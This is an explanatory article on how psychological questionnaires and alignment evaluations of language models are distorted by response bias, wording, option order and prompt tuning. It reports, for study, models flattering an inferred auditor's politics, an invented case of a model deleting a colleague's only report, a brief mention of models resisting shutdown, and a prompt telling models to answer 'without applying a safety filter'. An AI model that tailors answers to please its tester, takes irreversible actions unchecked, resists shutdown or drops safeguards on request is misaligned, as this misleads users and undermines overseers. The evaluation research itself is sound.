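Many questionnaires include reverse-coded items, on which agreement counts against the trait. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Models often agree with both, as Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire and compared the answers with those of about a million people. On a scale from 1 to 5, their measure of "agree bias" works out as:

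> agree bias = average rating of ordinary items + average rating of reverse-coded items − 6

A person who rates the ordinary items 4 and the reverse-coded ones 2 has a bias of 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything has a bias of 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, the score a model would get by rating both kinds of item 3.75 on average. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but still within the human range.

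The problem isn't confined to old models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and used answers from 20,993 people for comparison. They split each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias:

> trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
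>
> bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

F is the average rating of the ordinary items, R is the average rating of the reverse-coded items, and 3 is the middle of the scale. Three invented respondents to a set of questions about anxiety show how this works:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Disagrees with everything | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

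A questionnaire with only ordinary items would give the first two respondents the same score.

F and R were negatively correlated among people on all five traits (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Some models leaned toward low ratings, so the bias isn't only a tendency to agree.

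These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of a single model's answers that is bias. If developers train their models to have similar, pleasant personalities, the models' traits will vary little and bias will make up most of the variation between them. But the bias was often large too. Even the commercial models had about twice the typical person's bias on openness and extraversion, although their bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

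A tester who wants simpler questions may be tempted to replace reverse-coded items, for example by changing "I keep my cool" to "I lose my temper." Removing these items would make the questionnaire look more reliable, but the tester would lose the means of detecting the bias. Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers looked very consistent on questionnaires with almost no reverse-coded items, scoring 0.85 to 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well items agree. On balanced questionnaires, consistency fell to about zero.

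*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. When the researchers strongly biased large models toward a trait, the score on the matching scale rose 98–100% of the time. When they biased the models the other way, it fell 95–97% of the time. The scales also had high alphas. These score changes show that a model can take on a character, but they don't show that it has one by default, and response bias can inflate alpha. The MMPI's built-in consistency check did flag some models' answers as untrustworthy, which may be the test's most useful function for language models.

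### Stable answers that don't predict behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with three established questionnaires and compared the scores with the models' behaviour on a related task.

| Construct | Questionnaire | Related task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for men and women |
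| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Giving advice on everyday dilemmas |

To check the effect of wording, they had GPT-5 rephrase each item and two researchers adjust the result. They also gave both versions to 150 Americans, because people don't answer reworded questions identically either. Most models gave the same answer to both versions about as often as people did. The clearest exceptions were two small Gemma models, whose consistency on the racism scale fell below the human range in every run.

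Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28% of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 19% of the sexism items. Choosing at random from five options would produce a match 20% of the time. The models ran at settings that allow some randomness, so some answers would have changed anyway. But when the researchers changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", most models kept at least 75% of their answers, so randomness probably explains only part of the effect of reversing the options.

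The scores also correlated with one another much as expected from theory. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). Taken alone, these results would be fairly good evidence for the questionnaires, apart from the trouble with option order.

However, the scores didn't predict behaviour. Their correlations with the related tasks were weakly positive at best, and were negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women, which can count against a candidate for a managerial job. Within several model families, the larger models had lower racism scores but gave more unequal housing recommendations.

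Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter doesn't. This would also explain why the questionnaires agree with one another, since a model that recognises a sexist statement can probably recognise a racist one. Making the statements clearer would then make the scores less informative. The evidence is limited to one task per construct and 16 models (a 17th couldn't follow the task instructions). It still shows that a questionnaire can give stable answers under rewording without being valid.

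### Forcing a model to take sides

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to models used prompts designed to force a choice.

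When Röttger and colleagues left out the forcing instruction, none of their ten models chose an option every time. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only six were refusals to answer.

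Unlike a request for digits, the instruction "You have to pick one of the four options" can change the content of a reply as well as its format. A reply that argues both sides doesn't mean "agree". If the test is supposed to show whether a model takes sides, the instruction undermines it by requiring the model to take one. If the tester wants to know which way the model leans when it has to choose, the instruction is closer to a clarification, but the result applies only to situations where someone forces a choice.

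How a prompt forces an answer also matters. Some prompts added a threat such as "or I will lose my job". With these threats, the Llama 2 models largely stopped giving valid answers, while an older version of GPT-3.5 gave more. Both GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts.

Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B express a clear stance in free text, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction. This one-sided pattern suggests that at least part of the difference comes from a tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other. Reverse-coded versions of the statements would help separate that tendency from a change in political position.

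Small changes in the question also changed the scores. On scales from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. The general direction was more stable than the exact position, since both models stayed on the left and libertarian side under all ten wordings.

Later work mostly supports this. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to eight models under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the language often moved their scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The smallest model scored near the centre, but its individual answers leaned left or libertarian only half the time, as random answers would. A score near the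 centre can therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it is hardly responding to the statements.

One of their instructions told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. The item had been measuring, in large part, whether models reject the premise, so the instruction changed what was measured, even though a tester might defend it as a way to stop models from arguing with the question.

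*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports greater stability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed their votes on parliamentary motions when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, although smaller models sometimes did. Allowing open answers may also reduce the effect of wording, but it doesn't remove it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's preferred terms with the other side's moved ten models' average stance by 0.91 to 0.97 on the paper's scale in multiple-choice tests, and by 0.55 to 0.58 in open text.

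### Guessing what the tester wants

A political question can also reveal something about the person asking it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. They kept the questions the same and varied one sentence about the asker.

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
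|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as an academic researcher changed the share by no more than 5 points. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe an unidentified asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, models also said this asker wanted the Democratic-leaning answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary political tests partly measure how models accommodate the person they imagine is testing them.

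The shift is large, but the explanation is less certain. A left-leaning model might report that an asker wants the left-leaning answer because the model considers that answer correct. Some models may also have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in that role. The models that began furthest left moved furthest right, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of accommodation. But those models had further to move, so the same pattern would appear if all six ended up in roughly the same place for any reason.

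For someone rewording a test, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Adding a sentence of background about the user to make a question seem more natural can change the result far more than paraphrasing the question does.

### Seven requirements and a call for new tests

*Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 studies that gave psychological tests to models against seven requirements drawn from the professional standards for testing people.

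| Requirement | What researchers need to show | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scores stay stable across repeated runs and rewordings | Evidence in some studies, often of only one kind |
| Validity | The test measures the intended construct in models | No evidence in most studies |
| Suitability | The model can handle the form of the questions and answers | The requirement that studies addressed most often |
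| Undisclosed material | The model hasn't seen the test in training | No precautions in most studies |
| Validity for every model | The test works for each model in a comparison | One thorough check among ten studies |
| Valid translations | Each language version works | Two studies used several languages, and one of them used validated translations |
| Transparent use | Others can reproduce the test | Fully met by two studies |

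No study gave evidence of meeting all seven requirements, even though Löhn and colleagues accepted any evidence as enough. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, and most tested only GPT-3 or its successors.

Rewording helps meet several of these requirements. Researchers use it to check reliability, to turn a task with dolls into a written story, and to avoid questions that a model has memorised. But an edited item needs new evidence that it still measures the construct. Nine of the studies changed their items to avoid training-data contamination, but only one gave such evidence, by showing that scores on the original and rephrased items agreed.

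In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate test items using people's answers, so before interpreting a model's score as they would a person's, researchers would have to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in people and models.

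A human-like score is weak evidence of a human-like trait. In one large sample, people's average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. If half the items are reverse-coded, a model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly 3, which is within that range.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define traits that distinguish models from one another and build tests for them. They acknowledge that this leaves basic questions open, such as whether a model counts as one individual or a population, and which models would form a representative sample. They also accept that benchmarks can usefully rank models without measuring anything like human intelligence.

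Their argument is strongest against treating a model's score like a person's. A human questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted what models do, so the mismatch that Jung and colleagues found is a more serious problem than the questionnaire's origin. New tests also need to predict what models do. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced an early one, which expanded 71 items from human questionnaires into a much larger set of questions about everyday situations, partly because models refused to answer nearly half the questions on the human tests. Situations are probably closer to real use than self-descriptions, but the new questions were still multiple-choice, so a preference for certain options could affect the scores.

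### Prompt variation in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people want it to, for example by being honest. They usually measure what a model does rather than how it describes itself. This avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, but the results may still depend on wording.

A small experiment in mid-2026 examined this with 14 models and three tests. The tests measured honesty, whether models would attempt to persuade someone, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experimenters sorted possible changes to the prompts into tiers by how much they expected each to matter, from formatting and typing errors up to tone, sentiment and framing. They had GPT-4o mini write 26 variations of each prompt.

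Contrary to expectations, changes from the higher tiers didn't consistently have larger effects, and more capable models weren't consistently steadier. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the original prompt. This pattern was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

The experiment could have missed fairly large effects. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two base prompts, with four runs of every variation, so each model gave eight replies per variation. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of its score over eight replies is √(0.25 / 8), or about 18 percentage points. The lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence that one kind of change matters no more than another.

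Presenting a situation as hypothetical was the only change with a consistent effect, and it raised sycophancy scores. Less capable models were affected more, though much of that trend came from a few weak Llama models. But a hypothetical question is arguably a different item, because agreeing with someone about an imaginary plan may have no consequences. A tester who wants to measure the effect of wording alone should probably leave out such changes or report them separately.

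### When the ambiguity belongs in the test

Suppose a tester gives a model access to a shared folder and writes "Clear out the old project files." The folder contains a colleague's only copy of a report, and the model deletes it. The instruction is flawed as a test of whether models disobey a ban on deleting reports, because it doesn't contain a ban. But if the tester wants to know whether models check before doing something irreversible, the vagueness should stay, since real users often give instructions like this.

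The tester can learn more by adding different sentences. These figures are invented:

| Added sentence | Runs in which the model deletes the report |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| "Old means last opened before 2025," where the report falls under this definition | 32% |
| "The report in this folder is the only copy." | 12% |
| "Ask before deleting anything that can't be replaced." | 2% |

Defining "old" makes almost no difference, so the model's uncertainty about that word probably doesn't explain the deletions. Saying that the report is the only copy reduces deletions considerably, which suggests that the model often deletes it because it hasn't checked for other copies. Whether that sentence is a clarification depends on whether the test is supposed to measure checking. The last sentence names the behaviour that the tester hoped to see, which is similar to naming the method in the bakers' problem.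 The 2% is good evidence that the model follows an explicit rule, but it is little evidence of how cautious the model is without one.

In 2025, researchers disagreed in a similar way about whether unclear instructions explained some models' resistance to being shut down.

A test of caution, like the faux pas test, also needs reversed items. For example, if the folder contains only duplicates and the user has clearly asked for an empty folder, a model should delete them without asking.

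## One wording for every model or the best wording for each

In the invented test with the shared folder, the same model deleted the report in 2% to 32% of runs, depending on the added sentence. A tester who wants to publish one figure has to pick one of those sentences. The choice gets harder with two models, because a sentence that helps one may not help the other. The tester can give every model the same wording or look for the best wording for each, and the two policies can rank the models differently.

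### Three quantities behind one score

One evaluator may want to know how models perform on the same prompt under identical conditions. Another may want to know how well a model works for a typical user, which means averaging over the ways people phrase their requests. A third may want to know the best performance they can get from a model with reasonable effort.

Suppose two models take a set of problems like the bakers' problem, with three wordings. All the figures are invented.

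| Wording | Share of users who write this way | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's standard instruction | 20% | 72% | 68% |
| The question alone | 60% | 50% | 74% |
| The question plus "Write out your working first" | 20% | 84% | 70% |

The ranking depends on which quantity the evaluator is after:

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical conditions (standard instruction) | 72% | 68% |
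| Typical user (average weighted by share of users) | 61% | 72% |
| Best wording for each model | 84% | 74% |

Model A wins the first and third comparisons and loses the second by 11 points. Even when both models get the same wording, the result depends on which wording is used. B would have led by 24 points if the benchmark's makers had used the question alone.

The last row suits a company that writes its own prompts, and the middle row suits one whose customers type their own questions. A government institute testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm also needs the last row, since a determined person will try many wordings. The first row takes the least work to produce and suits someone who has already settled on a prompt and needs to choose a model.

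The typical user's row is the hardest to fill in because testers seldom know how users write. *CreditAudit* (2026) approximates typical use with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that represent routine variation, such as asking for concise answers or for only the option letter. *Position* (2025) varies the questions instead, and reports that seven small models' accuracy on a benchmark's own wording differed systematically from their accuracy across natural phrasings. Neither method guarantees that its variations resemble what real users type or occur in the same proportions.

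Averaging can also hide that one model scores higher in one setting and lower in another. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, average over wording and option order but report separately any setting that a published result would specify, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt. On the ARC-Easy science questions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

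Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, though, and its drop on ARC disappeared when the researchers presented the two examples as earlier turns of a chat. That reversal apparently depended more on the format of the examples than on their number.

### What official guidance holds constant

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Otherwise a difference between two scores might come from the grading, although even a constant scorer favours models that happen to answer in the form it accepts. Under the guidance, whether evaluators should also hold prompts and settings constant depends on their purpose. If they want to know what a model can do, they learn little from a prompt that works badly for it.

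Evaluators who revise a prompt should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The Network also wants them to record the settings they discarded. If a tester tried 20 prompts for one model and two for another, the comparison was lopsided, but readers couldn't tell that from the final prompts alone.

The Network drew on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The Network takes three principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The first two can conflict, as the invented table shows, because a prompt shared by everyone may resemble hardly anyone's real use. The draft's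 term for elicitation, "performance optimization", describes the aim of the third row well but fits the second row badly.

In their comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton objected to the draft's emphasis. They argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and urged NIST to make reliability an objective too. As of early December 2026, a list of updates from NIST showed no final version, but it also omitted the January draft, so it is weak evidence that no final version exists.

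Both documents are mainly about capabilities. The Network explicitly leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, so its advice to look for a model's best performance doesn't apply to the shared folder test. There, "best" could mean the wording that leads to the fewest deletions or, for someone looking for dangerous behavior, the wording that leads to the most.

### Picking the best of twenty

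Trying many wordings and reporting the highest score exaggerates a model's ability even if all the wordings are equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of 20 wordings, meaning that it would solve 60% of an endless supply of similar items. On 100 items its score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

> √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 scores therefore averages

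> 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The extra 9 points are luck. Trying only five wordings would add just under 6 points, and using 400 items instead of 100 would halve the inflation.

This calculation assumes that the errors for different wordings are independent, as they would be if each wording had its own 100 items. Normally all 20 wordings share the same items. If the sample contains many hard problems, all 20 scores are lower, and picking the best one doesn't remove that error. Picking the best wording can raise the score only through items that the model solves with some wordings and not with others.

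The share of the variance that comes from such items is what Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. If s is that share, the best score averages

> 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 × √s

| Share of variance from items that change with the wording (s) | Average best score of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% (independent errors) | 69% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 0% | 60% |

For most of the models they tested, the share was roughly a quarter to a half, though luck would probably matter less with 20 careful paraphrases than with their wider range of changes. But even 5 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

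The inflation does most harm when it affects only one model's score, for example when a developer tunes the prompt for its own model and runs its rivals on the default. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults meaningfully changed the ranking. Some of the advantage may be real, since one of the prompts may suit the model better, but scores on the items used to choose the prompt can't separate that from luck.

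### Held-out items

A tester can remove the luck by choosing the wording on one set of items and reporting the score on held-out items, which the tester keeps unseen during tuning and uses only for that score. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets.

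| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory items | 2–5 items | Trying out prompts by hand and reading the replies |
| Tuning items | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Held-out items | 20–30% of items | The final score, after tuning has ended |

A tester with 100 items might split them into sets of 4, 72 and 24. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring of the 20 equally good wordings would average about 71% on the 72 tuning items. The same wording would average 60% on the held-out items, because luck on the tuning items doesn't carry over to them.

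This removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. With 24 items, the standard error of the final score is 10 points, so a single evaluation could easily give 50% or 70%. With 240 held-out items out of 1,000, it is about 3 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a tester with a very large set of items needn't use 70–80% of them for tuning. A tester with only 100 items might reasonably hold back more than 24. Tuning on fewer items could mean choosing the second-best wording, but that may lower the score by only a point or two, while a 10-point standard error makes the final score nearly useless for comparing models.

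Held-out items also lose their value if the tester uses them more than once to make a choice. A tester who runs all 20 wordings on the held-out items and publishes the highest score has used them as tuning items.

Held-out items can't detect a hint that every item shares. Suppose all the problems resemble the bakers' problem, and the tester adds this sentence to the template: "First subtract whatever goes unused, then multiply by the number of days." The sentence gives away the plan on the held-out items just as it does on the tuning items. Three invented wordings, all with an original accuracy of 60%, might look like this:

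| Wording | Best score during tuning | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the original, but lucky | 71% | 60% |
| Clears up a misreading | 80% | 80% |
| Names the method | 80% | 80% |

A high held-out score shows that the gain will recur on similar items with the same wording, but not that the items still measure planning. To check this, the tester has to examine the added words or try them on a solver that can calculate but can't plan.

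Automatic prompt optimizers make this problem more pressing. These programs have a language model propose new prompts, score each one and keep the best. Because they select only by score, they don't distinguish between a sentence that explains the answer format and one that explains how to solve the problem.

### Repairs during the final run

Sometimes an evaluator discovers an ambiguous instruction only in the final run. The Network lets evaluators fix bugs and rerun the affected items if they document it, but it expects them to develop their prompts on separate data.

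One published set of elicitation guidelines, written mainly for tests of whether models can act autonomously, allows more. It separates "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. The tester may repair spurious failures even in the final run, either by rerunning the task or by counting it as a success. Attempts to overcome real failures have to stay within the development tasks. (Failures whose fix helps on some tasks but hurts on others can go either way.)

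If an instruction was ambiguous and the model interpreted it reasonably, the failure is spurious. A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. The tester may add facts that would help on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, but a model that lacks a fact or hint needed for only one task has a real limitation. This rule helps catch hints written for individual items, though it would allow the sentence about subtracting and multiplying if every task were a bakery problem.

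Repairing only failures can raise scores, as one-sided reviews of benchmark items do. This is less of a problem for the guidelines than for a leaderboard, because they are meant to estimate what a model could do after some further improvement, and underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. They also recommend that evaluators try the whole procedure on a familiar model and let outsiders check the transcripts. But their makers describe the recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet confirmed by experiment that the categories are valid.

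### Rankings after tuning for each model

Several recent studies gave each model its own prompt and found that rankings changed. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that companies choosing a model should always tune the prompt for each candidate, because they will tune it before using the model anyway. The researchers tuned prompts for five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five tasks from the software company SAP. When an optimizer rewrote only the instructions, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings averaged 0.23, which means that only about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. When the optimizer also chose worked examples, on the public benchmarks only, τ averaged 0.36.

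These values are much lower than the 0.9 that Lunardi and colleagues found for paraphrases of the questions. With only five models, which may have been close together to begin with, a few small changes are enough to produce values this low. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimization only once. The optimizer could have found a better prompt for one model by chance, so some models might have changed places again on a second run. The models are anonymous, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

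Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, give enough detail to see why the order changed. They started from HELM, a framework that runs many benchmarks with a standard prompt for each, and compared five prompting methods on six models. Taking each model's best method changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Two of the reversals involved the same pair of models:

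| Benchmark and prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, HELM's standard prompt | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, asked to reason step by step | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, best of five for each | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench, HELM's standard prompt | 21.0% | 34.0% |
| MedCalc-Bench, asked to reason step by step | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench, best of five for each | 35.3% | 34.7% |

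The optimizers never saw the test items, but Aali and colleagues picked each model's best method by its test score, so some selection bias remains. With 1,000 items and five prompts, luck should add less than 2 points to the best score on average. That could account for Claude's final 0.6-point lead on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, but not for the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude also leads when both models get the same request to reason step by step, so that reversal doesn't depend on choosing each model's best method.

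This is probably because o3 Mini, as a reasoning model, writes out its working even without being told to. HELM gave both models the same standard prompt, which didn't include that instruction, so Claude mostly had to answer without writing out its working.

A shared prompt with an instruction to reason step by step improved accuracy nearly as much as tuning did. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% with the shared prompt and to 66.3% with the two optimizers. An evaluator who can't tune a prompt for every model may get most of the benefit from a shared prompt that lets every model write out its working.

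Newer models still respond differently to prompt optimization. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimizers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Before tuning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 26.3%, compared with 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 31.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. After tuning, Flash Lite reached 33.9%, while Muse Spark's best was 32.7% and no optimizer improved Luna's average. Lesort and colleagues chose the best optimizer by its score on the test puzzles, but three of the six put Flash Lite ahead of the best results of the other two models. Its lead over Muse Spark is only about a point, roughly as much as scores varied between repeated runs.

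They then gave each tuned prompt to the other models. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven others, while the prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker system that selects from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models. So a shared prompt can unintentionally favour the model it was developed on. A tester who wants identical conditions should develop the shared prompt on several models, or on one that isn't in the comparison.

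Flash Lite's gain may not come from clarification. Its best prompts consisted of about 78% examples and 22% chess advice, with no added formatting instructions. Examples can also show a model the answer format, but only 4.9% of Flash Lite's original replies were counted as illegal moves, a category that includes some badly formatted replies, so better formatting probably explains only part of the gain. If the test is meant to measure how well the model finds moves without advice, the tuned prompt supplies some of the skill being measured. The gain extended to held-out puzzles but didn't clearly carry over to games. In short games against a chess engine, the average quality of Flash Lite's moves improved slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

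### The same conditions for people and models

Identical wording can also create unequal conditions when testers compare models with people. Participants in a psychology experiment usually receive instructions and practice before the scored trials, and may be told when they make a mistake, while a model often gets only the test item.

Andrew Lampinen examined such a case in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022). Earlier research had suggested that models were less reliable than people on sentences with one phrase nested inside another, where it is easy to match a verb with the wrong noun. But the people had received instructions and training that the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they outperformed the people. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people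 may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone had made the general argument in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines face similar constraints on showing what they know. For example, if an image-recognition program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, people should choose from the same list instead of naming the picture in their own words.

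Examples in a prompt may teach a model the task instead of merely explaining it. That is a fair concern, but Lampinen's reanalysis suggests that practice may do the same for people. If both groups practise, the comparison is fairer, though it now measures performance after practice. Anyone interested in performance without practice would have to withhold practice from both.

Giving people and models the same materials also doesn't guarantee that they get equal help. A person may understand from one sentence what a model needs three examples to pick up, or vice versa, and the two have very different experience. Firestone's approach allows for this by adapting the task to each, but the tester then has to judge how much adaptation is enough. If a tester picks the best of 20 prompts for the model but gives people a first draft of the instructions, the model gets better wording, and its score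 on the chosen prompt may also be high partly by chance. It would be fairer to put similar effort into refining the people's instructions with a pilot group and the model's prompt on tuning items, and then test both on new items.

For the bakers' problem, the tester could tell both groups to answer in digits and give them two practice problems with solutions. Two subtractions such as 30 − 4 would teach only the answer format, while two stories about unsold cakes would also teach how to solve the problem, and people and models might not learn that equally well from two examples.

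## Preregistration and the choice of wording

Most wordings a tester might consider are defensible, including practice problems about subtraction and practice problems about unsold cakes. But a tester who has already seen how each choice affects the scores will find it hard to choose impartially, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a tester believes that a prompt confuses a model and rewrites the prompt. The tester stops if the score rises, but if it falls, rereads the new prompt, finds a real flaw in it and tries again. Each step is reasonable, but the tester is using the scores to decide when to stop rewriting. If none of the rewrites has any effect, and the tester compares the wordings on fresh items each time, the score will rise by chance about half the time. Within three attempts, about seven testers in eight will see a rise and conclude that clearer wording helped.

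Trying only one rewrite doesn't remove the problem. A tester who sees the answer 784 to the bakers' problem will add "together", while one who sees "three hundred and sixty-four" will ask for digits. Both changes are reasonable, but each depends on the replies the tester happened to see. If the tester then tries the new wording on the same items, the result partly reflects how well that wording was fitted to those failures. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

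In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman and her colleagues describe how easily researchers can end up adjusting a model after seeing its test results. They explained the problem to six doctoral students in machine learning, gave them a prediction task, and then asked what they would have tried if their test scores had been disappointing. Three described steps such as retuning the model and running it on the test data again, which would compromise the result unless they reported those steps in full. Six students are a small sample, but they had just heard why such steps are a problem.

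Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, wording, scoring and analysis before seeing the results, usually on a website that dates the record. Readers can then tell which findings the researcher predicted. Researchers call a test of such a prediction confirmatory, and a search for patterns worth testing exploratory. Preregistration allows both, but makes it harder to present an exploratory finding as confirmatory.

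Medicine adopted preregistration first, and psychology followed after many of its findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing bias, although researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

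### An early call from language processing

The current proposals for preregistration in AI follow an earlier one from natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. They proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance about the hypothesis, data, parameter settings, measure of success and analysis.

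None of the questions in *Preregistering NLP research* is about the wording of prompts, probably because many researchers at the time trained a model for each task instead of giving instructions to a general one. The paper also recommends registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. This removes one motive for searching for a wording that gives a publishable result.

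*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue. One objection is that few NLP studies collect new data, so most researchers could explore a dataset before registering a "prediction" about it. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem, because anyone can run a released model on a public benchmark before filing a plan.

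### The free choices in an experiment

Vaccaro's paper at the machine-learning conference ICML argues that experiments on the behaviour of models are especially open to this kind of search. Experiments with people also involve many choices, but each new version takes money and time. Traditional benchmarks take little of either to rerun, but their items and metrics are fixed. An experimenter who writes new prompts for a model can vary them freely and test each version quickly and cheaply.

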